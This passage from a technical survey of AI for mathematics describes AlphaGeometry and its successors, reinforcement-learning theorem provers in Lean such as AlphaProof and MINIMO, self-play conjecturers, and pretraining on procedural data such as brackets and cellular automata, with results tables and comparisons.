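- The two triangles therefore have three equal pairs of sides, so angle ABD equals angle ACD.
- D lies on BC, so angle ABC equals angle ACB.

Tracing back from the last fact, the program reaches AB = AC and the midpoint D but not E, so it drops E. The conclusion mentions only A, B and C, so the program moves the construction of D into the proof. The problem in the training example is to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the solution begins by constructing the midpoint of BC. If the program had instead picked the fact that AD is perpendicular to BC, D would have been part of the problem and the example would have had no auxiliary construction.

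The program starts with the answer, just as a program can create integration problems by differentiating. Guessing a useful point to add to a diagram can be very hard, but the program only has to leave a point that is already in the diagram out of the problem statement.

The language model has to learn these constructions because the engine cannot make them. The engine only derives facts about the points it has, and eventually it can derive no more. No program can try every point that could be added, because there are infinitely many.

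AlphaGeometry first runs the symbolic engine on a new problem. If the engine doesn't find a proof, the language model generates a construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram", and the engine runs again with the extra point. AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 most promising sets of constructions and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

### AlphaGeometry's results

Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises. After 72 hours on 100,000 processors, they had about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were unique. About nine million of the unique proofs contained auxiliary constructions. The longest proof had 247 steps.

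The language model started from random weights and trained on no human-written data. It trained first on all 100 million proofs and then on the nine million with auxiliary constructions. The first phase helped even though the engine does the deduction during a search, perhaps because whether a construction is good depends on what the engine can deduce from it.

The main test used 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which appeared in the training data:

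| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with older hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training phase | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second training phase | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Trinh and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems. The comparison is approximate, because they converted contestants' partial marks into fractions of a problem. They also translated the problems into AlphaGeometry's language by hand and left out those that language could not express.

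Traceback can also improve a theorem by finding premises that its proof doesn't use. It found one in AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 problem, so the program had proved a more general result than the translated problem required.

### AlphaGeometry2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to every part of the system. The new language can express 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, because it also covers moving points, linear equations between angles or lengths, and problems that require finding the size of an angle.

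The new engine can handle two names for the same point. For example, to prove that the intersection of lines a and b lies on a circle, the language model can add a second point where a meets the circle. If the engine proves that this point also lies on b, the two points must be the same. The engine is also over 300 times faster. Its average running time on 25 hard problems fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

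A faster engine made larger and more varied training data possible. The random diagrams are up to twice as large as before, some proofs are ten times as long, and half of the roughly 300 million theorems need auxiliary constructions. During a search, several language models now work in parallel and share the facts the engine has proved.

AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems on a test that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. The original system solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve an estimated 40.9. Six of the eight failures were problems that its formal language still cannot express. AlphaGeometry2 scored lower on another test, solving 20 of 30 difficult problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used.

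All the synthetic theorems still came from random diagrams, but some of the language models had already been trained on human mathematics. Chervonyi and colleagues compared one of these with a model of the same size trained from scratch. After both were trained on the synthetic theorems, they performed equally well, so human mathematics gave no clear advantage to a single model. The two models did better together, however, because they suggested slightly different points.

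### Solving the problems without a neural network

Other researchers have since shown that much simpler programs can solve many of the same problems. One old algebraic approach, Wu's method, gives every point coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and checks whether the conclusion follows.

In the isosceles example, let B = (−1, 0), C = (1, 0) and A = (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes

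(x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y²,

which simplifies to 4x = 0. The base angles are equal if y/(1 + x) = y/(1 − x), which simplifies to 2xy = 0. Since 2xy is 4x multiplied by y/2, the conclusion is true whenever the premise is. This proof needs no midpoint.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, got it to solve 15, 14 of them within five seconds each on a laptop. Their software could not express four of the remaining problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a language model. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry system together solved 27, because Wu's method could solve two that AlphaGeometry could not. The main drawbacks of Wu's method are that it can run out of memory and that people cannot easily read its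 proofs.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a stronger challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, has an engine like AlphaGeometry's but no neural network. With auxiliary points added at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same number reported for AlphaGeometry.

HAGeo uses hand-written rules to choose better points. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks among such points at random, adds up to six rounds of them, and runs the engine again. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of 30 problems.

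This does not mean that random points are as good as AlphaGeometry's suggestions, because HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster and can handle two names for the same point. The 30 problems are also too few, and mostly too easy, to separate the methods well. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 olympiad-level problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo's rules |
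|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of points matters on this larger test. The same engine solved 263 problems with points chosen by HAGeo's rules and 204 with random points. AlphaGeometry solved 177, which probably understates what it can do, because the researchers gave it a much smaller search than in its original test so that it could run on one 64-core machine. They did not test AlphaGeometry2 on these problems.

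Duan and colleagues also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes, so they count 24 solutions instead of 25. A mistake in a symbolic engine could affect training too, since the engine generates the proofs that the language model learns from.

### TongGeometry and Euclid-Omni

Some later systems use more human data than AlphaGeometry did. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) used statistics from 196 olympiad problems to guide their system, TongGeometry, towards promising diagrams. In 30 days on 10,368 processor cores, it generated 6.7 billion problems that need auxiliary constructions.

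TongGeometry fine-tunes two pretrained language models on these problems. The first suggests constructions and the second estimates how many more steps the proof needs, much like the policy and value outputs of AlphaZero's network. The system solved all 30 IMO problems in at most 38 minutes each, on a machine with 32 processor cores and one graphics card. Without the second model it solved 28, and its engine alone solved 18.

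Human guidance may have helped most with the quality of the problems. Competition organisers tend to like symmetrical problems, and about 61% of TongGeometry's theorems are symmetrical, while AlphaGeometry's random theorems are mostly asymmetrical. After two strong contestants had reviewed a batch, TongGeometry's team submitted ten problems to competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a 2024 Beijing contest that helps select China's national team, and two reached the shortlist of an American olympiad. Chervonyi and colleagues argue, however, that random diagrams avoid leaking test problems into the training data and may lead to theorems outside existing human knowledge.

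*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system of the same name that used far less synthetic data than AlphaGeometry. Its engine follows the axioms of Euclid's *Elements* more closely and can also calculate lengths, angles and areas. The engine solved 16 of the 30 problems alone and 22 with a language model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when Trinh and colleagues reduced its training data to 20 million theorems.

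Some of this gain in efficiency comes from human data, because Euclid-Omni's language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already trained on mathematical text. It is also over 40 times larger than AlphaGeometry's. The synthetic problems still helped, since general-purpose models solved only 17 problems when they suggested constructions for the same engine.

The scores on the 30 IMO problems show how much each system gains from auxiliary points:

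| System | Source of auxiliary points | Engine alone | With auxiliary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Language model trained from scratch | 14 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models, some pretrained | 15 | 30 |
| HAGeo | Random choice | 15 | 25 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written rules | 15 | 28 |
| TongGeometry | Pretrained language models | 18 | 30 |
| Euclid-Omni | Pretrained language model | 16 | 22 |

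Auxiliary points let every system solve between six and 15 more problems, so Trinh and colleagues were right that they are important. But choosing the points at random, with a fast engine, already adds ten. AlphaGeometry's score was therefore weaker evidence that its training worked well than it seemed in 2024. Learned suggestions may matter more on the hardest problems, since both systems that solved all 30 use them, but these systems also have better engines and searches than AlphaGeometry.

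### Why the method suits plane geometry

Trinh and colleagues list four things a field needs for their method to work: a computer representation of its objects and definitions, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Plane geometry has all four. A few relations between points can describe most problems, and a program can always extend a diagram by adding another point. The engine can derive many facts from almost any diagram, usually within seconds.

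Other fields also need something like auxiliary constructions. A proof of an inequality, for example, may depend on introducing an expression that does not appear in the problem. But few fields have an engine that can derive so much from random premises. Trinh and colleagues say that computer representations of combinatorics are still at an early stage, which makes it hard to state and sample problems, and that building a strong engine for a new field takes deep expertise. In their review *AI for Mathematics* (2026), Ju and Dong also conclude that such systems may need substantial changes to work in other areas of mathematics. Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry2 cannot handle inequalities, three-dimensional figures or problems with a variable number of points.

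General proof software covers much more of mathematics but lacks these advantages. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the geometry library for the proof assistant Lean had so many gaps that researchers could not state many olympiad problems in it. At the 2024 IMO, DeepMind therefore used its Lean-based system, AlphaProof, for the other subjects and gave the plane geometry problem to AlphaGeometry2, which solved it within 30 seconds.

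## Learning to prove theorems inside a proof assistant

AlphaGeometry's engine finds proofs by itself, but it covers only plane geometry. A proof assistant such as Lean can express most of mathematics and check every step of a proof, but a person or another program has to choose the steps. The rules of chess similarly determine which moves are legal but not which are good, so researchers have trained theorem provers with methods close to AlphaZero's.

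### Lean as an environment

At every point in a proof, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. A user or neural network enters a short command called a tactic. Lean runs it and displays the new state, or returns an error if the tactic does not apply.

Poesia, in *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Formal Mathematics*, introduces Lean with a proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. This needs a proof because the usual definition of addition says only that n + 0 = n and that n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. In ordinary notation, the proof could go like this:

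| Proof state | Tactic | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prove 0 + n = n | Use induction on n | Two new goals, one for zero and one for k + 1 |
| Prove 0 + 0 = 0 | Apply the definition of addition | Goal proved |
| Given 0 + k = k, prove 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 | Apply the definition of addition | The goal becomes (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 |
| Given 0 + k = k, prove (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 | Replace 0 + k with k | Goal proved |

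Researchers only have to add a reward to turn this into reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaProof receives −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the proof into separate goals, only the longest branch counts, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The proof above has four steps but scores −3, because the induction adds −1 and the longer of the two branches adds −2.

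### What the checker guarantees

The tactics build a complete record of the argument from the axioms to the conclusion, and a core part of Lean called the kernel checks this record. The kernel rejects mistakes that a language model could make convincing in English, so the reward is unusually reliable.

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Mismatches are common in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean. For *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 problems that other researchers had translated automatically. They removed every problem that GPT-5 mini flagged as unprovable because of a translation error, which left 3,323.

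A valid theorem can also be worthless. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example that starts with ten true statements, joins every pair with "and", then does the same with the results. Ignoring small factors, this produces 100 valid theorems after one round, 10,000 after two and 10 quadrillion after four.

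A prover that learns by trial and error therefore needs a supply of statements worth attempting. Every game of chess begins from the same position, but each theorem gives the prover a different starting point, and the rules of logic do not determine which ones it should try. MINIMO and AlphaProof get their statements in very different ways.

### MINIMO

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduced MINIMO, a system that invents all its own problems. It starts from random weights and a list of axioms, without any human theorems or proofs, so its training is data-free and tabula rasa. The researchers trained it separately in three subjects: propositional logic (the logic of words such as "and", "not" and "if"), arithmetic, and group theory (the study of operations that can be undone, such as rotations). MINIMO uses Peano, a simpler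 proof language than Lean's, which supplies a finite list of possible actions in each proof state.

In MINIMO, one network writes the conjectures, chooses the proof steps and estimates whether a state will lead to a proof. With random weights it would write gibberish, so a program restricts it to symbols that can legally come next. In arithmetic, for example, "the successor of" needs a number after it, so the network cannot continue with an equals sign. Every finished conjecture is well formed, though it may be false. MINIMO discards any that are still incomplete after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time.

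MINIMO aims to generate conjectures that are hard for the current network but still provable. It measures difficulty by the probability that the network would choose exactly the steps in the proof it found. If a proof has three steps and the network gives them probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the proof's probability is 1%. In each batch, the program labels the least probable 10% of proofs as hard, the most probable 50% as trivial and the rest as easy. MINIMO trains the network to write conjectures that match these labels, then prompts it for hard ones. As the network improves, proofs that were once improbable become probable, so the conjectures have to become harder too.

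In each round, MINIMO tries to prove 200 conjectures with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. It proves only about 10–20% of the first batch. To learn from the failures, it uses hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever the search did prove as if it had been the goal. For example, MINIMO may fail to prove the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0 but prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. It then trains on 2 + 1 = 3 both as a true conjecture and as an example of a successful proof. A single round can produce hundreds of new theorems this way. When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, the conjectures in all three subjects stopped being challenging.

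After five rounds, the proofs were longer but still short:

| Subject | Average steps, first round | Average steps, late in training | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |

MINIMO also got better at theorems chosen by people, although it never trained on them. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version proved the arithmetic theorem (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

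The conjectures mostly became harder by becoming longer. By the last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, and multiplying by it changes nothing, so both sides are longer ways of writing e. Poesia and colleagues trace this to MINIMO's inability to add its theorems to a library and reuse them. Human mathematicians build on earlier results, and without them a proof may be exponentially longer.

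### AlphaProof

AlphaProof has the same basic loop, in which a network proposes steps, a search explores them and a checker verifies the result. But it relies on human mathematics at every stage:

1. A network with three billion weights learns to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then trains on about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person used there. These come from Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs.
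3. A language model based on Google's Gemini translates about one million human problems into about 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these statements, and learns from the attempts by reinforcement.

Mistranslations do little harm here, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A scheduling program randomly chooses which of the two to try on each attempt. The search limit starts at 250 simulations and rises by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000. Statements that AlphaProof can already prove reliably get only a thousandth of the weight of those classed as interesting, so it rarely attempts them again.

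This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days. Although it was modelled on AlphaZero, it still used some human data. Most of the training data came from AlphaProof's own searches, but 10% was human-written examples from Mathlib, according to the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the problem. A program generates many variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and AlphaProof runs its reinforcement learning loop on them. For example, if the problem is to find every function with a certain property, a variant might be to find only the linear ones. By solving the variants, the network can learn techniques that also work on the original.

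The gains on past IMO problems, which experts had translated into Lean by hand, depended heavily on the subject:

| Method and computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

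The last row uses 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search. It raises the success rate by 19.5 percentage points in algebra but only 6.8 in combinatorics.

The 2024 olympiad had the same pattern. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. The three it solved included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The comparison with contestants favors the programs, because people first translated the problems into formal language and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

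One of AlphaProof's solutions shows how much it gains from Mathlib. A 2020 olympiad problem is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1, where a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. AlphaProof's proof begins by citing a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². It then gives a few hints to a standard tactic that finishes the proof, whereas MINIMO would have had to derive everything from the axioms.

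These results do not prove that a strong prover needs human data. MINIMO attempted about 1,000 conjectures of its own and had no way to accumulate lemmas, while AlphaProof had 80 million statements and far more computing power. Nobody has yet shown what a system like MINIMO could do with a growing library and AlphaProof's resources.

### Conjecturers and provers built from language models

Later systems combine the two approaches by starting with a language model trained on human text and having it invent new theorems to practise on. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes an influential example, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) of Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma. A conjecturer proposes statements just beyond the prover's current ability, and the prover attempts these along with the original training problems. Both then train on the results. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*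 (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the conjecturer as taking a known theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and producing a related theorem.

According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP tends to concentrate its conjectures on a few topics, even when it starts from varied theorems. Its conjectures can also become needlessly complicated, as MINIMO's did, and Dong and Ma added filters to remove inelegant ones.

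Dong and Ma are also among the authors of the 2026 work by Bailey and colleagues, which tries to solve this problem with a method called Self-Guided Self-Play. It uses three copies of a prover with seven billion weights, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B:

- The conjecturer receives a problem that the solver has not yet solved and writes a simpler, related one.
- The solver makes eight attempts at each problem.
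- The guide scores each new problem from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the unsolved problem and the clarity of its statement.

The conjecturer's reward resembles the proposer's in *Absolute Zero*, which is 1 − s for a success rate of s and zero if the solver never succeeds. Here, though, the reward is multiplied by the guide's score, and it is also zero for the easiest 30% of problems in each batch. A convoluted problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts might have a guide score of 0.2, so its reward would be 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clean problem that the solver gets right four times in eight might have a guide score of 0.9, so its reward would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Without the guide, the convoluted problem would earn more.

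Bailey and colleagues ran this for about 200 rounds on the 3,323 problems. Without the guide, the conjecturer drifted towards statements of the form "A or B or C". These made up over 80% of its output late in training, but less than 10% of the original problems. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these statements than of the guided ones, but solved fewer of the original problems.

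The guide nevertheless helped only a little. The researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of problems it would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Giving the conjecturer an unsolved problem to work from mattered more, since with neither this nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A conjecturer that never trained, as in AlphaProof's work on variants, also helped less than one that did, because the solver soon learned to solve every problem it produced.

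The full method's estimated limit was about 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the small model had also solved more of the problems than a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 671 billion weights. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the small one had trained on the same problems for many rounds. The result shows that self-play can find proofs for a fixed set of hard problems, but it is little evidence of whether the small model is better at new ones.

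The guide also reflected some human taste, because the researchers read the problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to give problems with those flaws lower scores.

### When the set of proved theorems grows exponentially

Chen and Li asked under what conditions a conjecturer and prover can keep improving. They treat theorems as points in a graph whose edges join similar theorems. The conjecturer moves at random from a known theorem to one of its neighbours. The prover tries to prove it and, if it succeeds, trains on the new theorem and its proof.

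They make five assumptions, where p is a fixed success rate such as 50%:

1. The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training works. Given enough examples from a collection of proved theorems, the new prover succeeds at least p of the time on all but a small fraction ε of that collection.
3. For every possible prover, the success rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
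4. A program can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected. In the simplest case, this means that for any finite set of theorems, if one adds up the number of edges at each theorem, at least a fraction 1/κ of the total leads out of the set.

The third assumption lets the system move beyond its training data. If a prover succeeds on one theorem with probability at least p, it must succeed on each neighbour with probability at least p/2, so a reasonable number of attempts will find a proof. The fifth assumption ensures that there are always many new neighbours to move to.

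Under these assumptions, Chen and Li prove that after t rounds the number of theorems on which the prover succeeds at least p of the time is, with high probability, at least

C · [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t),

where C is a positive constant that depends mainly on the starting theorems. This grows exponentially if ε < 1/(2κ²). Suppose the graph is an endlessly branching tree in which every theorem has four neighbours, which gives κ = 2. The training error must then stay below 12.5%. With an error of 5%, the bound grows by about 18% per round, or 27-fold over 20 rounds. If the theorems instead formed a single endless line, a stretch of 1,000 known theorems would have only two new neighbours, one at each end, and the guarantee would not apply.

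It is unknown whether real mathematics satisfies the assumptions. The third is especially demanding, because a small change to a statement can turn an easy theorem into a very hard one, or a false statement. Chen and Li suggest this assumption could conceivably hold for some families of problems, and give an example in which a prover can reduce each problem to its neighbour with a single multiplication.

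The theorem also counts worthless results equally with important ones, so a prover could satisfy it by learning ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts all the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. If two provers can prove the same number of theorems, the one whose theorems are more widely spread scores higher. They also describe a conjecturer that chooses among neighbouring statements to increase this spread, which addresses repetition more directly than judging each theorem's elegance.

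### The strongest systems in 2026

The most capable mathematical systems are now general language models trained on human text. In 2025, a version of Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal scores at the IMO, a year after AlphaProof's silver. Barkeshli and colleagues report that within a few months, several AI systems could solve nearly all the problems in sets at the level of the Putnam competition for undergraduates. AI systems solved most of First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, within a week of its release. They have also solved many of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, which experts designed to be as difficult as possible for AI.

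These successes were checked in different ways. FrontierMath tests final answers, which a program can verify, but a correct answer may come from faulty reasoning. The 2025 olympiad solutions were proofs in ordinary language, so human graders had to score them. Research proofs written in English also need human checkers, and only a few people may be qualified to check them.

Lean has also checked other work by AI systems in full. Barkeshli and colleagues write that AI agents were indispensable in completing formal proofs of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, and of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The agents contributed hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean code. Mathematicians had already proved these theorems on paper, and the new work put the proofs in a form that a machine can check. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have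 to trust the agents, but they still have to confirm that the formal statements and definitions match what mathematicians mean.

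## Pretraining on formal languages and other generated sequences

A network can learn from procedural data, such as strings of brackets, without a proof checker or anything else to verify its answers. It learns by predicting the sequences, which can require it to copy, keep track of nesting, and work out a rule from examples. In pre-pretraining, researchers train a network briefly on this data before the usual pretraining on text.

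### What a network has to work out

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, give this example of a valid string in a language with two types of bracket:

( [ ] [ ] )

After the first four symbols, the next one can be any opening bracket or "]", but not ")", even though the first bracket is still open. To predict this, the network has to match the two inner brackets and find the latest bracket before them that is still open. In a long string with 128 types of bracket, that bracket may be far back. A common variant, k-Shuffle Dyck, also lets pairs cross, as in ( [ ( ] ) ).

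A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at the same time by the same rule, which looks only at each cell and its neighbours. In the following example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and cells beyond the edge count as 0:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |

Suppose a network has seen the first three rows but not the rule. The first cell of the fourth row sits below a 0 that has a 0 on its left (the edge) and a 1 on its right. The same pattern, 0 0 1, occurs in the first row, and the cell below its middle is 1, so the network can predict 1. The first three rows contain every pattern it needs for the fourth. If each sequence follows a different rule, memorising rules helps little, and the network has to infer the rule from the sequence. Ordinary text sometimes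 requires something similar, as when a reader sees the start of an unfamiliar surname for the second time and can complete it only by finding the first occurrence.

### Early transfer experiments

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to experiments by linguists. In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on music and artificial grammars, then tested them on human language. Others later trained networks on more artificial languages and on simple algorithms such as sorting. In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights on brackets, then on 1.6 billion tokens of text. According to Stern and colleagues, its perplexity was about 2% lower than without the brackets. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so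 lower is better. A 2% improvement would reduce a perplexity of 20 to 19.6.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, moved further from language by training models on the output of random computations, chosen before he knew the task. The models could pick up patterns in real data from context alone, and larger models did this better.

### Neural cellular automata and procedural pretraining

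Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, reported the largest gains. Their automaton is a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell holds one of ten values. A small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next value from the 3 × 3 block around it, and every training sequence uses a new random network. Some of these networks freeze the grid and others produce near-noise. To measure complexity, the researchers compressed each sequence with gzip, and they kept those that stayed above half their original size.

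Models with 400 million to three billion weights were trained on 164 million tokens of this automaton data, then on text, mathematics or code. Their perplexity was typically 4–6% lower than that of models that started from random weights. On one web corpus, the largest model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster, counting the automaton tokens. Training first on automaton data also worked better than training first on brackets or, more surprisingly, on an equal amount of extra web text. It even worked better than a first phase with ten times as much text. The effect on reasoning tests was mixed. The share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

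A possible mechanism is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After automaton training, Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads that perform the matching step as in networks with random weights. Training on text can also produce induction heads, so this comparison does not show that training on automata is better at producing them.

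*Procedural Pretraining*, by Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), tested simpler tasks, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. In one experiment, a tiny network was given 30 pairs of markers and values and had to find the value for a given marker. Its accuracy was about 10% without procedural training and 98% after training on brackets. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, the best tasks no longer helped. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so the gain comes from specific structure in the weights, not just their size.

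Jiang and colleagues then measured how much ordinary data this could save. After training on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a small model reached the same loss on web text with 55% of the usual 655 million tokens. It needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics. Gains persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Even in the best case, the model learned from hundreds of millions of tokens of human text, so pre-pretraining can reduce a model's dependence on human data but does not eliminate it.

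The two groups disagree about which layers hold the useful structure. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers mattered most for both text and code. Jiang and colleagues found the same for pure code, but for text they got better results by keeping only the feed-forward layers.

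### Grammar or retrieval

Michael Hu and colleagues proposed that pretraining on brackets helps by acting as a grammatical prior, with nested brackets preparing a network for nested phrases. Two later studies cast doubt on this explanation.

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained first on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. Music and grammars worked best, although humans also make music. The best models needed about 60% of the usual tokens to reach the same loss, and even random numbers helped slightly. But scores on language tests did not reliably improve, and training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss much more than any of the other data did.

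Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the grammatical explanation in larger models, with 500 million to seven billion weights, and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Their main measure was the average score on ten general benchmarks. They also used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and a retrieval test in which the model has to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text. These are the changes for models with three billion weights, averaged over four mixtures of training text:

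| First phase | General benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss on retrieval (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets that may cross | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers showing the pairs | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Pretraining on crossing brackets improved retrieval in all 12 combinations of model size and text. It improved grammar in nine, but only one of those gains was larger than the fluctuation between checkpoints. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that brackets and automata help because they require a network to find a specific earlier position, whereas removing duplicates only requires it to remember which symbols have appeared. This conclusion rests on only four tasks, and removing duplicates was one of the best tasks for the smaller models that Jiang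 and colleagues trained.

The general benefit persisted at larger scale. After 100 billion tokens, the bracket-trained models with three billion weights were still 1.2 to 1.6 points ahead, and on one mixture this saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. At seven billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points. The gain nearly disappeared when the later training contained only code and mathematics. It was zero at three billion weights on the mixture used for Olmo 3, and the researchers could not identify why.

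In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on sequences that describe a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", for example, the model has to predict that the stack holds A and C. The models then trained on text, and finally on questions that take several steps, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. Scores on one set of questions rose by up to 3.9 points, although the models predicted text no better than before. The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the previous one. They did not appear when the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, which returns the oldest item first, or moved the stack data to the end of pretraining.

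### The case against a separate first phase

Stern and colleagues argue that earlier studies made procedural data look better than it is. They reproduced the automaton result and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then started the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, at random values much closer to zero. Both models improved, but the ordinary one improved more and the gap closed.

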